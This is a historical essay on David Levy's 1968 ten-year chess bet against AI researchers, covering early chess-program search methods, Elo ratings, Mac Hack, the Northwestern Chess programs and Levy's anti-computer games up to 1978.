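# David Levy's 1968 Chess Bet Against Computers and What Followed

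## Chess programs and chess ratings in the late 1960s

In August 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, bet the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years. Three more researchers, Donald Michie, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later took shares in McCarthy's side of the bet, and Levy won it in Toronto in 1978. He kept playing against programs until 1989, when one named Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Programs have since become stronger than any human player.

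How far off the four researchers were depends partly on how well programs played in 1968 and how they did it. By then, chess had been a test problem for thinking machines for almost two decades. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first published article on the subject, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which laid out methods that programmers were still using when Levy made his bet. Shannon granted in his abstract that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that a solution would act as a "wedge" for attacking similar problems of greater significance.

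Chess suited this purpose because its rules and goal are exact but playing it well is hard, and because people regarded skill at it as a mark of intelligence. According to the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Shannon argued that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a program would be world champion within ten years. Rushton and Marsland (1973), in *Current Chess Programs*, reported a belief that the techniques of a master-class program would also apply to theorem proving and natural language processing. Ensmenger adds that chess was practical to work on. Players already had a notation for moves, many recorded games and a calendar of tournaments, so programmers could easily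 find data and test their programs against people. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, pressed to justify the expensive computer time he spent on chess, called the game the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments.

### How a program chose a move

To choose a move, a chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own answers to each reply, and so on, which produces a branching tree of possible continuations. Programmers measure the tree's depth in ply, where one ply is one move by one side. In principle a program could play perfectly by following every branch to the end of the game, but no computer will ever be able to search that many. Ensmenger puts the average game at 84 ply, with 38 legal moves at each, which works out to 38^84, or about 10^133, lines of play.

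So the program stops after a few ply and uses a formula, called the evaluation function, to estimate who stands better in each position it has reached. The main term is material, and UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) gives the values Shannon used: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Smaller terms cover things like king safety and the soundness of the pawns. In the simplest version, the program multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a score of +1 means White is ahead by roughly the value of a pawn, and −1 means the same for Black.

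The scores at the ends of the branches are not enough to choose a move, because the opponent's moves also determine which branch the game follows. Minimax handles this by assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. A simple example is a tree two ply deep, in which White can play A or B and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of White's move |
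|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −1 |

The highest score in the table, +3, is possible after move B, but Black would choose the other reply, which leads to −1. Each of White's moves is therefore worth the lowest score Black can force after it, so White should play A. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the final positions in the same way, taking the lowest value when it is Black's turn and the highest when it is White's.

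A program can skip much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose it has calculated that A is worth +1, and the first reply it examines to B scores −1. B can then be worth no more than −1, whatever the second reply scores, so the program drops B without examining that reply. Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw built this method, called alpha-beta pruning, into a program in 1958. Ensmenger names McCarthy, Levy's opponent in the bet, among several others who seem to have discovered it independently.

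The saving depends on the order in which the program takes the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four positions. With 38 moves at every turn, a tree five ply deep has about 79 million end positions; alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs to score only 56,315 of them (38^3 + 38^2 − 1). Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, but a decent guess still helps a great deal, and programmers put much of their effort into improving those guesses.

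Even so, five ply was a lot for the machines of the time, and programmers had to choose which positions to examine. One option was full-width search, or brute force, which examines every legal move to a set depth except those that alpha-beta shows to be irrelevant. Shannon called this Type A and expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred Type B, now usually called selective search, which uses rules of thumb to pick a few plausible moves in each position and ignores the rest. Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* quotes his reasons: the machine should follow forceful lines as far as possible, evaluate only reasonably settled positions, and waste no time on pointless variations. Human players work in roughly this way. However, the rules may discard the best move, and the program cannot recover it by searching the remaining moves.

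Most chess programs in the years around the bet used selective search, which programmers routinely combined with minimax. Rushton and Marsland, who submitted their survey in 1972, described one program that examined the whole tree, Gillogly's TECH, and found that most of the others used elaborate scoring to trim it. COKO III, which Kozdrowicki wrote with a colleague, extended its tree along whichever path its chess rules rated most likely to succeed. Ensmenger, who treats minimax largely as the brute-force method, writes that it had driven out all other approaches by the end of the 1960s, but that is too early a date for the end of selective search. Gillogly had meant TECH only as a baseline for comparison, and it evaluated the final positions in its search by material alone. It still finished second in the second US computer championship, ahead of programs with far more chess knowledge.

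Rushton and Marsland thought this result deserved attention, but they remained unconvinced by brute force, the method that later won out. They doubted that any program guided by an evaluation function would reach master strength. They compared such a program to a small girl lost in a cornfield who inspects the stalks around her when she needs to see over them.

### The horizon effect

Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes a peculiar kind of blunder, which Levy described in a 1979 interview with the magazine *Omni*, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be…*. In his example, a program searching four moves deep is about to lose a knight and can find no way to save it. If the program gives up a pawn first, the opponent spends time taking the pawn, and the capture of the knight falls beyond the fourth move. The program therefore counts only the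 loss of the pawn, and gives it up. On its next turn the knight is in as much danger as before, so the program looks for something else to sacrifice to delay the capture. By the time it loses the knight, it has lost several other things as well.

The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this error the horizon effect and, in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), traced it to the way programs scored the last position of a line. A count of material is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a piece and the other is about to take back. Programs therefore added a quiescence search, a short extra search that typically followed captures until the position was quiet. In one of Berliner's examples, White's bishop has only one retreat, and Black can then trap it there with a pawn move. A three-ply search detects this. But if White first pushes a pawn and Black takes it,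 those moves use up two of the three ply, and the bishop's retreat becomes the last move searched. The quiescence search then finds no capture that wins the bishop and never tries Black's trapping pawn move, which is not a capture, so the program scores the bishop as safe. Berliner had watched programs make this kind of mistake for five or six moves in a row and turn a large advantage into a hopeless position.

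He also described a reverse form, in which a program uses an advantage too early. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion. The program advances it at once because a three-ply search shows that this wins a knight for the pawn. With two quiet bishop moves, White could have promoted the pawn to a queen without Black being able to give up the knight for it, but the promotion lay beyond the program's three-ply horizon.

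Searching a little deeper only moves the problem further ahead. Some programmers made their programs extend any new best line by two ply to check whether the gain held up. This caught threats that took one move to carry out but missed slower ones. Berliner judged from experience that a master must look 14 or more ply ahead at least once a game, while the best programs searched about five. A human who avoided captures and checks and built up threats slowly could therefore expect a program to notice those threats too late.

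### Ratings and titles

Chess players measure strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will divide the points between them, a win counting as one point and a draw as half. In the form now usual, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

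Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point advantage raises the expected score to 0.64, a 200-point advantage to 0.76, and a 400-point advantage to 0.91, or about nine points in ten games. After a tournament, the federation raises the ratings of players who scored more than expected and lowers the ratings of those who scored less.

A chess rating describes a player's strength only relative to others in the same pool, because predicted results depend on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Early chess programs mostly had US ratings. The US Chess Federation and the world chess federation, FIDE, calculated ratings from separate pools of players, and FIDE adopted Elo's system only in 1970. In those years, a US rating and an international rating with the same number did not represent the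 same strength.

The US federation also sorts players into classes. Krakauer, in his recollections of the MIT chess program Mac Hack, lists them as Class A (1800 to 1999, the top amateur class), Class B (1600 to 1799), Class C (1400 to 1599, an average tournament player), Class D (1200 to 1399, a strong social player) and Class E (1000 to 1199). Experts (from 2000) and masters (from 2200) rank above these classes. FIDE awards separate titles, which players earn through results in international events and keep for life. The highest is grandmaster, followed by International Master, which Levy held by the time he played the deciding match.

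### Mac Hack

Mac Hack was the best chess program in the world at the time of the bet. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a good chess player, began writing it in November 1966. He had seen an earlier MIT program, which the student Alan Kotok and others had based on McCarthy's research, and thought he could do better. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he gave Mac Hack fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of the game.

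Mac Hack was a selective program. According to Rushton and Marsland, it gave each legal move a plausibility score, kept the more promising ones and searched the resulting tree with alpha-beta. Its evaluation function added up terms for material, pawn structure, king safety, control of the centre and a piece ratio that helped it judge exchanges. It normally looked five ply ahead before the quiescence search, as Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* records, and it was the first chess program to keep a table of positions it had already scored, so it didn't have to analyse a position again when a different order of moves led there. Marsland (1990), in *A Short History of Computer Chess*, judged it clearly superior to all earlier programs and to most casual players.

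Mac Hack was also the first program to enter human tournaments. On 21 January 1967, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, members of the MIT laboratory took a teletype by taxi to a Boston chess club and connected it by telephone to the computer, a room-sized PDP-6 a few miles away. The program's first opponent, Carl Wagner, was rated 2163 and won in 55 moves. Over the weekend Mac Hack lost four games and drew one, against a player rated 1365. The tournament director, Benjamin Landey, called the program a beginner, very weak in the endgame but capable of "a couple of pretty combinations", in a *Chess Life* report reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017). Mac Hack's first provisional rating was 1239. According to the rating formula, a player of exactly that strength would get about one draw in every hundred games against Wagner and lose the rest.

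MacHack improved quickly as Greenblatt worked on it. According to Bill Wall's *MacHack Attack* (2008), by the end of 1967 it had played in four tournaments, with 3 wins, 12 losses and 3 draws, and had beaten a human player rated 1510. It scored a quarter of the points, as would be expected of a player rated about 190 points below the average opponent. The US federation's published lists gave it provisional ratings of 1338 in June and 1493 later that year.

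Other accounts put Mac Hack's strength between 1400 and 1500, which is Class C. CASTAC also mentions a performance rating of 1820, the highest the program reached in those years, but a performance rating reflects only one event. Over five games, winning one game instead of losing it can change the rating by about 150 points, so the lists are a better guide.

Mac Hack nonetheless impressed computer scientists. In May 1968, three months before the bet, *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Kuck, 1968) called it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game and noted that it had won a Class D trophy in Massachusetts. Mac Hack also beat Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher and prominent critic of AI, after Greenblatt's colleagues invited him to play. The program's admirers felt that the win answered his dismissive writing about chess programs. Greenblatt himself remarked that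 Dreyfus was not much of a player, so the game, though widely publicized, is weak evidence of the program's strength.

Programs were still far below master strength. A player rated 1500 can expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a master rated 2200, and International Masters are generally stronger than that. Mac Hack improved rapidly in its first year, but this pace did not continue. Berliner wrote in 1974 that no program had yet achieved a stable rating above Class C.

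## The terms of the bet, from letters and recollections

Levy and the four researchers never put the bet in writing, as Levy confirmed in 2005 when the computer scientist Monty Newborn interviewed him for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). The terms therefore have to come from recollections, mostly Levy's own in the interview, an account he published while the bet was still running, and a 1979 letter about who had paid him. His recollections can be partly checked against a 1971 note from McCarthy's computer files and a 1977 press release from Carnegie-Mellon University, where Michie was spending a semester.

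### The party in Edinburgh

In 1968 Levy was a programming assistant in the computer science department at Glasgow University, where he helped undergraduates with their exercises. After a colleague told him about research on chess programs, he began to consider a doctorate on the subject, which led him to Donald Michie in Edinburgh. Michie had been a wartime codebreaker and then a geneticist before he turned to machine intelligence. According to *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on the history of game-playing programs, Michie wanted the department he founded to produce an intelligent robot and a computer that could master chess. He invited Levy to his annual summer workshop to meet other people in AI. John McCarthy of Stanford University, a friend of Michie's and a regular at the workshops, also attended.

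One evening during the workshop, Michie and his former wife, Anne McLaren, gave a party. Levy and McCarthy were talking on a sofa when McCarthy suggested a game of chess. McCarthy played fairly well for someone who did not enter tournaments, but Levy won. McCarthy conceded that Levy could beat him, but said that "within ten years, I'm sure there'll be a computer program that can beat you." Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier, at a computing conference in Edinburgh, he had easily beaten the program that Alan Kotok wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. But he was judging by an old program, which Mac Hack had since overtaken.

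Levy had played a lot of poker at university and described himself as brash about bets, though he normally made them only when he expected to win. He asked McCarthy if he wanted to bet on it, and McCarthy asked how much. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, suggested £500, nearly seven months' pay, but did not really expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy told Michie, who was sitting on the floor nearby, about the offer, and Michie replied, "Can I have half the bet?" Levy thought Michie's enthusiasm persuaded McCarthy to accept. They shook hands and agreed that Levy would collect the money if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

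*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives an earlier version of the story, which Levy had already published in a 1976 book, two years before he knew how the bet would end. *Počítače a šach* ("Computers and Chess"; Filman, 1983), a Czech translation of a 1981 review, quotes the same passage from the 1976 book. The earlier and later versions differ in small ways. Michie sits a couple of feet away in one and about ten feet away in the other, and in the earlier one Levy answers McCarthy with a politer form of "put your money where your mouth is". The game, the ten years, the £500 and Michie's half are the same in both.

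The interview deserves more caution where it is the only source. Levy was recalling events from more than thirty years before, and he made mistakes. He first dated his match against Deep Thought to 1991, then corrected himself to 1989, and he didn't remember a match against the Soviet program Kaissa that Newborn asked him about. He also said that £895 was less than $2,000, although it was about $2,240 at the exchange rate he used in his book. The transcript has errors too. It places Glasgow 14 miles from Edinburgh, probably because the typist misheard "40".

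### How the stake grew

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, was the next to join. Levy thought this happened at Michie's workshop the following year, when a talk on chess led to a conversation about when computers would play at master level. Papert was even more dismissive of Levy's chances than McCarthy and Michie had been, and said he would bet on five years rather than ten. Levy told Papert that five years would be unfair to him and offered ten years for £250, which Papert accepted at once. Papert would have lost a five-year bet in 1974, when Berliner wrote that no program yet had a stable rating above Class C.

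From 1971, Levy was master of ceremonies at the annual computer chess championships of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). At one of these he talked to Ed Kozdrowicki and Dennis Cooper, the programmers of COKO. Kozdrowicki knew from his own work how hard chess programming was, but he was sure that Levy would lose, and he too took a £250 share of the bet. Around 1974, Michie telephoned to ask whether he could raise his stake from £250 to £500, and Levy was delighted to agree.

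| When, according to Levy | Who | Amount added | Total staked against Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | McCarthy | £250 | £250 |
| August 1968 | Michie | £250 | £500 |
| Probably 1969 | Papert | £250 | £750 |
| 1971 or soon after | Kozdrowicki | £250 | £1,000 |
| About 1974 | Michie | £250 | £1,250 |

Levy had to match each of these amounts, so by the end he was risking £1,250, about seventeen months of his 1968 salary. He made each agreement separately, and his opponents had no formal pool. He discussed Papert's share with McCarthy in 1971 but was not sure how closely McCarthy followed the rest. The thesis *A Checkered Past* probably combines two stages of the bet when it says that four researchers had already staked £1,250 by 1971. Its account of the party cites Levy's interview, in which the total was £1,000 until Michie's telephone call.

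The later bettors also knew more about their opponent than McCarthy did. In August 1968 Levy was the champion of a country he called very weak at chess, and he was not certain that McCarthy knew he held even that title. He became an International Master in 1969 by scoring two-thirds of the points in a qualifying tournament for the world championship. When Kozdrowicki joined and Michie doubled his stake, they were betting that a program would beat an International Master, with less time left for it to do so.

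Michie's increase came with a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped to develop. Levy accepted this too. He thought Michie was planning to go into chess programming, either writing code himself or leading a team, and had ideas that he expected to work. Michie's confidence went against the general mood. A year or so earlier, the mathematician James Lighthill had cited chess as a disappointment in a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, noting that masters still beat the best programs easily.

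Levy did not explain how much money was staked on the side bet, or whether Michie's extra £250 depended on it. The question never arose, since Levy did not lose. Michie had set himself a much harder target than the other three. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote Chess 4.7, the program that Levy faced in Toronto. If it had won, Michie would have won the main bet but lost the side bet, unless he could claim some part in the program.

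### What the handshake left open

Nobody at the party seems to have settled what it would mean for a program to beat Levy. McCarthy's remark could refer to a single game as easily as to a match. By 1977 the bettors were thinking of a match, since *Chess match* (1977), Carnegie-Mellon University's press release for a contest between Levy and the program Chess 4.5, describes the bet in those terms. The difference mattered to Levy because he won the match in Toronto but lost one of its games, and on the single-game reading his opponents could have asked for their money.

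Carnegie-Mellon University also set out some rules. If Levy lost or tied, he was entitled to a rematch, but if he won, the computer could not have one in that session. This favoured Levy, because he would not lose the bet over one bad day. The rules probably did not date from 1968. Levy's accounts of the party contain nothing so detailed, and a rule about one "session" makes sense only once the players have a session in mind. Michie had invited Levy to Pittsburgh for this contest, so the two may have worked out the rules then.

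Levy and the programmers planned six games in Toronto, compared with two in Pittsburgh. According to Filman, Levy needed only three points to win the bet, so a tied match would have been enough. That fits the original wording, since a program that ties with Levy has not beaten him.

The terms also favoured Levy because they did not oblige anyone to arrange a match. If the ten years passed without one, no program would have beaten him and he would collect. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying he saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He was probably right about the programs, but the delay meant that the researchers' side made its serious attempts in the last year and a half.

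Levy recalled no limit on the computer that a program could use. For the Pittsburgh contest, Slate and Atkin's program ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, which Carnegie-Mellon University called the fastest computer in the world. The bet also did not restrict how a program could choose its moves, although McCarthy had views on this. *Towards a New Chess Program* (1971), a short note stored under his initials that August, starts from the premise that "if Levy is to be beaten in 1978", someone will need a more scientific approach than any group had used at that summer's ACM tournament.

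The note then sketches a program that would search differently at different depths. For the first move or so it would plan explicitly, using features of the position to suggest goals and special searches to test whether it could reach them. Further down it would pick the most interesting position to examine next. Below that it would run an ordinary search that weighed positional factors as well as material, and at the deepest level a very fast search that counted only material. McCarthy also wanted the program to recognise threats explicitly and to have separate routines for the endgame. Such a program would have been a step towards the planning he hoped to see in AI. But Levy would still have owed him the money if a crude program on a fast machine had won. After losing, McCarthy told Levy that he had hoped for an intelligent opponent rather than a brute-force one.

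The accounts also disagree about the deadline. Levy remembered it as the end of August 1978, while Carnegie-Mellon University wrote that he would win if he had not lost "before August of 1978", a month earlier. The deciding match began on 26 August, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, and continued into September, past both dates. Levy won, and he never mentioned any dispute about the overrun. If the program had won in September, he could have argued that the ten years were already over.

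The end date of Papert's share was similarly unclear. If he joined in 1969 and had ten years from that date, his bet should have run until 1979. He paid in 1978 along with the others, so he must have understood it to end when theirs did.

### Who paid

Levy wrote to the newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association in February 1979 because so many people had been asking him whether his opponents had paid. Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints the letter. McCarthy, Michie and Papert had all paid promptly and "with good sportsmanship", as Levy said he would have done himself. Kozdrowicki, who by then worked at the Aerospace Corporation in California, had not paid, despite several telephone calls and letters from Levy.

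More than a quarter of a century later, Levy gave the same answer, telling Newborn that he had collected from only three of the four and that Kozdrowicki had "welched on the bet". If the other three paid in full, he received £1,000 of the £1,250: £500 from Michie and £250 each from McCarthy and Papert. The letter is good evidence that Kozdrowicki had not paid by February 1979, since Levy named him in front of colleagues who could have corrected him. It is weaker evidence about his reasons, which Levy did not give. Kozdrowicki may have disputed part of an agreement that existed only in conversation, or simply decided not to pay.

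### Pounds, dollars and the world champion

Writers on the bet often confuse two sums with the same digits. In his account, Levy converted the original £500 into $1,250, though at the official 1968 rate of $2.40 to the pound, $1,200 would have been closer. The final total, six years later, was £1,250. The chess.com blogger Ginger_GM, in *The History of Computer Chess*, gives the dollar figure as pounds and explains that £500 was worth around £1,250 "in today's money". British prices rose more than fifteenfold between 1968 and 2020, so the real equivalent is nearer £9,000. Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, uses the right currency but says Levy bet the whole £1,250 at the outset.

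Press reports from the last years of the bet are also imprecise about the amount. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) called it a $2,000 bet, which is about right, because the pound had fallen to roughly $1.75, making £1,250 worth about $2,200. Levy told the magazine that he would "need odds the next time", so he had evidently been betting at even money. Carnegie-Mellon University wrote in the same year of "many thousands of dollars", which is too high even for Levy's and his opponents' stakes combined.

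Creative Computing (1977) reported that Levy had "accepted a wager" from a group of computer scientists in 1968, and predicted that he would collect several thousand dollars. Levy recalled that he proposed the bet himself, to McCarthy alone, and that Michie joined in. Levy's account is the better one to follow because the magazine mentioned the bet only in passing, in a report on an exhibition. Carnegie-Mellon University similarly simplified the story by saying that Levy bet against all four researchers in August 1968.

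Many of the sources that agree with Levy depend on him, so their number is little help in judging his account. Chess Scotland's *New York* (2003) took its account from the website of the International Computer Games Association, of which Levy was president. The Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* is a catalogue entry for a photograph that he donated. McCarthy's short note is more useful because he was on the other side of the bet and wrote it in the middle of the ten years. It confirms that he was thinking of a win over Levy and expected the matter to reach a decisive point in 1978.

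This counts against Friedel's retelling, the most misleading one, in which the researchers predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years and Levy bet that none would beat even him. Friedel brought Levy to Hamburg for a televised game against a computer in February 1979, but he was writing 38 years later. In Levy's 1976 account, McCarthy predicts only that a program will beat Levy. Friedel may have been thinking of Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast of 1958, which was about the world championship.

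The two predictions required very different playing strengths. In 1977 Carnegie-Mellon University gave Levy's rating as 2375 and Bobby Fischer's as 2800. Fischer had been world champion until 1975. By the rating formula, a player rated 425 points below an opponent can expect to score about eight points in a hundred games. A program could have been good enough to beat Levy and win McCarthy his £250 while losing nearly every game to Fischer.

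## How Levy played against programs, and his games before the deciding match

Levy liked to take risks against human opponents. He told Newborn that he earned his International Master title with a sharp style, and that the complications frightened some opponents into playing badly and others into agreeing to a draw. Programs can't be frightened, and positions full of captures and threats suit the way they calculate, so Levy played them in almost the opposite way, with quiet moves and slow plans. In the chess column *Computer slayer*, Keene (1989) quotes Michie as saying that Levy called this style "do nothing — but do it very well."

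### Playing beyond the search depth

Levy divided chess into tactics, meaning captures, checks and direct threats, and strategy, meaning manoeuvres that gradually improve a position. In the *Omni* interview excerpted by Afflictor, he said that spectacular sacrifices were the easiest moves for a program, because it could calculate the whole sequence, and that subtle strategic moves were much harder. His example was a game in which Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, had to move his king out of check. Most players would have put it in the corner, where it is safer, but Tal moved it towards the centre because he expected an endgame in which he would need it there. He won that endgame by a single move. Levy thought that no search of ten or even twenty moves would have found the reason for Tal's choice.

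Berliner judged the Northwestern program similarly in March 1977. Carnegie-Mellon University reported his view that the program's tactics were of grandmaster quality but its strategy and long-term planning were only mediocre.

Levy made an unusual move early to get the program out of its opening book, a stored library of standard positions with a move for each. Chess 4.0's book had 5,000 positions. Masters had worked out the moves in the book, so Levy forced the program to calculate for itself.

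From then on he checked each of his moves for short tactical tricks. He told Newborn that he looked for any sequence of "three or five, or maybe even seven moves" in which the program could win material or do something else unpleasant. He was probably counting in ply, with each side's move counted separately, since a trick that begins and ends with the program's move has an odd number of ply.

He also kept the position closed, with the pawns blocking each other and few captures available. This left fewer tricks to check for and delayed the decisive play beyond the depth the program could search. Levy followed a very long plan, making moves that seemed pointless but would matter if the game developed as he expected. The program analyzed each position from scratch, and sometimes it weakened its pawns slightly or moved a piece away from an area Levy meant to enter much later.

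Michie thought that a program in a blocked position would sooner or later drift into a lost game without recognising it. A stronger player who knew less about computers might grow impatient, try some tactics before that happened, and get lost in the calculations. Something similar happened to Ildikó Mádl, a member of Hungary's Olympic gold medal team, in a game included in Keene's column. In a speed tournament in 1988, she chose a sharp opening against a chess computer sold in shops. She later threatened checkmate with a move that Keene thought might have unnerved a person, but the computer replied with a short sequence that won a pawn and exposed her king.

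### An inferior move in Pittsburgh

Levy's game against Chess 4.5 on 1 April 1977 is a good example of the method. Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, gives the moves and the time the program spent on each. Levy played Black and used a form of the Sicilian Defence on which he had published a book in 1972.

In this opening White can often exchange a knight in the centre for one of Black's. Strong players usually avoid the exchange, because Black recaptures with a pawn, which gives him more pawns in the centre and opens a file for his rooks. But the exchange also isolates Black's pawn at the edge of the board, leaving it with no neighbouring pawn to protect it. The Northwestern program's evaluation function counted an isolated pawn as a weakness, and Levy had noticed that the program often exchanged knights for this reason.

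Levy wanted that exchange, so he had to get the program to choose its own move. It played its first nine moves from its opening book. On his ninth move, Levy pushed his queenside rook's pawn one square, a move he knew was inferior, and the book had no reply. The program calculated for 70 seconds and exchanged knights.

The benefit took a long time to appear. The players exchanged queens on move 20, which made a sudden attack less likely. Between moves 26 and 28 the program pushed its own queenside pawns forward and exchanged one of them, after which no white pawn could stop Levy's isolated pawn, the one the program had counted as a weakness. Levy promoted it to a queen on move 41. The program had to give up a rook for the new queen, and Levy won on move 43. He could hardly have foreseen this finish on move nine.

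Frey thought that Levy had clearly exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans. Levy would probably have won with ordinary play too, because he was much the stronger player. Carnegie-Mellon University gave the ratings as 2070 for Chess 4.5 and 2375 for Levy. With that difference, the program could expect to score about 15 points in a hundred games. This figure was too high, because the program's rating was American and Levy's seems to have been international. Levy told Newborn that US ratings ran about 150 points higher than international ones, which would put his US rating near 2510 and cut the program's expected score to about seven points in a hundred games. Berliner's estimate that the program had a one-in-ten chance of winning was, if anything, too high.

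A weaker player's game is better evidence that the method itself worked. Michie described an informal game in which Dominic Lawson, a former county player of about 2250 strength, faced Deep Thought after about an hour of instruction from Levy. Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen about a month earlier, but Lawson got it into serious trouble before he ran short of time and lost. This was only one game, with 30 minutes on the clock, and Michie was then arranging Levy's own match against Deep Thought, which Levy lost despite the method.

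### The Northwestern program from 3.0 to 4.6

Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, two students at Northwestern, began writing a chess program in spring 1968, a few months before the bet. David Slate, a physics graduate student with a chess rating of about 2050, was writing a rival program, and in 1969 the three combined their work as Chess 2.0. Levy gave some help to this program, which he would later play against. According to Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, he tested Chess 2.0 at the University of London and in 1970 sent Slate a letter suggesting improvements. The programmers then produced Chess 3.0, which ran 65% faster.

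Chess 3.0 and its successors won the first three US computer championships without losing a game, according to ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973). But in a passage reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin wrote that their Chess 3.6 was just good enough to make reasonable-looking moves most of the time and not lose pieces to threats one or two moves long. They put it in low Class C, and it had stayed unbeaten because the other programs were no better.

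In 1973 the programmers rewrote their program as Chess 4.0. Earlier versions had used selective search, but they had come to distrust the routine that picked the plausible moves. After a suggestion from Frey, a colleague at Northwestern, they switched to full-width search, although it seemed more primitive.

The 4.x versions saved time in their full-width search by using iterative deepening. The program searched one ply deep, then two, then three, and used the results of each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next. The better ordering let alpha-beta skip so much work that the shallow searches saved more time than they took. From version 4.5 the program also used the "killer heuristic", which gives priority to a move that has just refuted another line. Like Mac Hack, it kept a table of positions it had already scored.

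Even after the change, Slate and Atkin (1988) record in *Chess 4.5*, the Northwestern program came only second in both the US championship and the first world computer championship in 1974. The Soviet program Kaissa won the world title. But the Northwestern program was doing better and better against people.

| Date | Version | Event | Score | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1974 | 4.0 | Tournament at Northwestern | 4.5 out of 6 | 1736 (performance in this event only) |
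| July 1976 | 4.5 | Paul Masson tournament, Class B section | 5 out of 5 | 1722 |
| February 1977 | 4.5 | Minnesota Open | 5 out of 6 | 2070 |
| April 1978 | 4.6 | Twin Cities Open | 5 out of 5 | 2040 |

The first real surprise came at the Paul Masson tournament in California, where the program won all five of its games against opponents rated from 1693 to 1784. Leaving draws aside, a player of the same strength as these opponents would do that only about once in 32 attempts, so the program was very probably stronger than they were, though a perfect score cannot show by how much. One opponent called it the strongest 1572 player he had ever seen. Frey wrote soon afterwards that Slate and Atkin had consistently put the program in about Class C. In *Second Appendix CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*, Frey (1983) later gave their estimate from early 1976 as about 1800, which is Class A. The lower figure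 fits better with how surprised Slate and Atkin were. The program had not changed since the 1975 computer championship, but it was now running on a faster machine.

In Minnesota, Chess 4.5 beat Charles Fenner, an expert rated 2016, in what Frey considered one of the best games a computer had played. Fenner offered a draw on move 24, but the program played on and won eight moves later. Its only loss was to Walter Morris, rated 2175. This tournament prompted Michie to arrange the match in Pittsburgh, even though Slate and Atkin were not optimistic about it.

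After Pittsburgh they made several changes and renamed the program Chess 4.6. It now used its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply to the move it predicted. They gave king safety more weight in the evaluation function and added more checks to the quiescence search. None of this gave the program a long-term plan. In August 1977 it won the second world computer championship, winning all four of its games, and then beat Kaissa in an exhibition game.

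These results put the program at about 2000 on the American scale, around the boundary between Class A and expert. The figure of 2070 came from only 16 games in three tournaments, and Wall gives the program's rating just before the Twin Cities Open as 1936. The program had improved greatly since 1972, when it was in low Class C, but it was still some 500 points below Levy.

### Levy's games from 1975 to August 1978

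| Date | Opponent | Conditions | Result for Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1975 | Programs on twelve boards, Minneapolis | Simultaneous exhibition | 10 wins, 2 draws |
| March 1977 | Chess 4.5 | Four blitz games | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| 1 April 1977 | Chess 4.5, Pittsburgh | Two-game match | Won the first game; second not played |
| 17 December 1977 | Kaissa | Two-game match | Won the first game; second not played |
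| August 1978 | Mac Hack, MIT | Two-game match | 2 wins |

In Minneapolis, Levy walked from board to board while each program took about three minutes per move. Newborn, who had entered his own program, Ostrich, was on stage and described the evening in *David vs. 12 Goliaths* (Newborn, 1977). Newborn expected Levy to finish in time for an early dinner. Levy was already using much of his later method, leaving the opening books as soon as possible and playing rather closed positions. His weak 25th move against Ostrich gave the program a chance to take the lead, but Levy recovered and won on move 50. The last two games went on well past midnight and ended in draws.

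Levy was lucky in both games. According to Newborn's *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship*, Slate and Atkin's Chess 4.4 was a knight ahead when its game ended, and Levy would probably have lost against best play. Against Treefrog, from the University of Waterloo, he left a rook where the program could capture it without losing anything in return, but Treefrog could not win. Both programs gained a decisive advantage but had no plan for using it. Chess 4.4 also lost a second game that evening, on Northwestern's slower CDC 6400. The faster machine may have helped in the first game, but two games are too few to measure how much.

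Levy's first recorded losses to a program came in March 1977, when he split four blitz games with Chess 4.5. Wall reports that the program had just given a simultaneous exhibition in New York, scoring eight wins, a draw and a loss.

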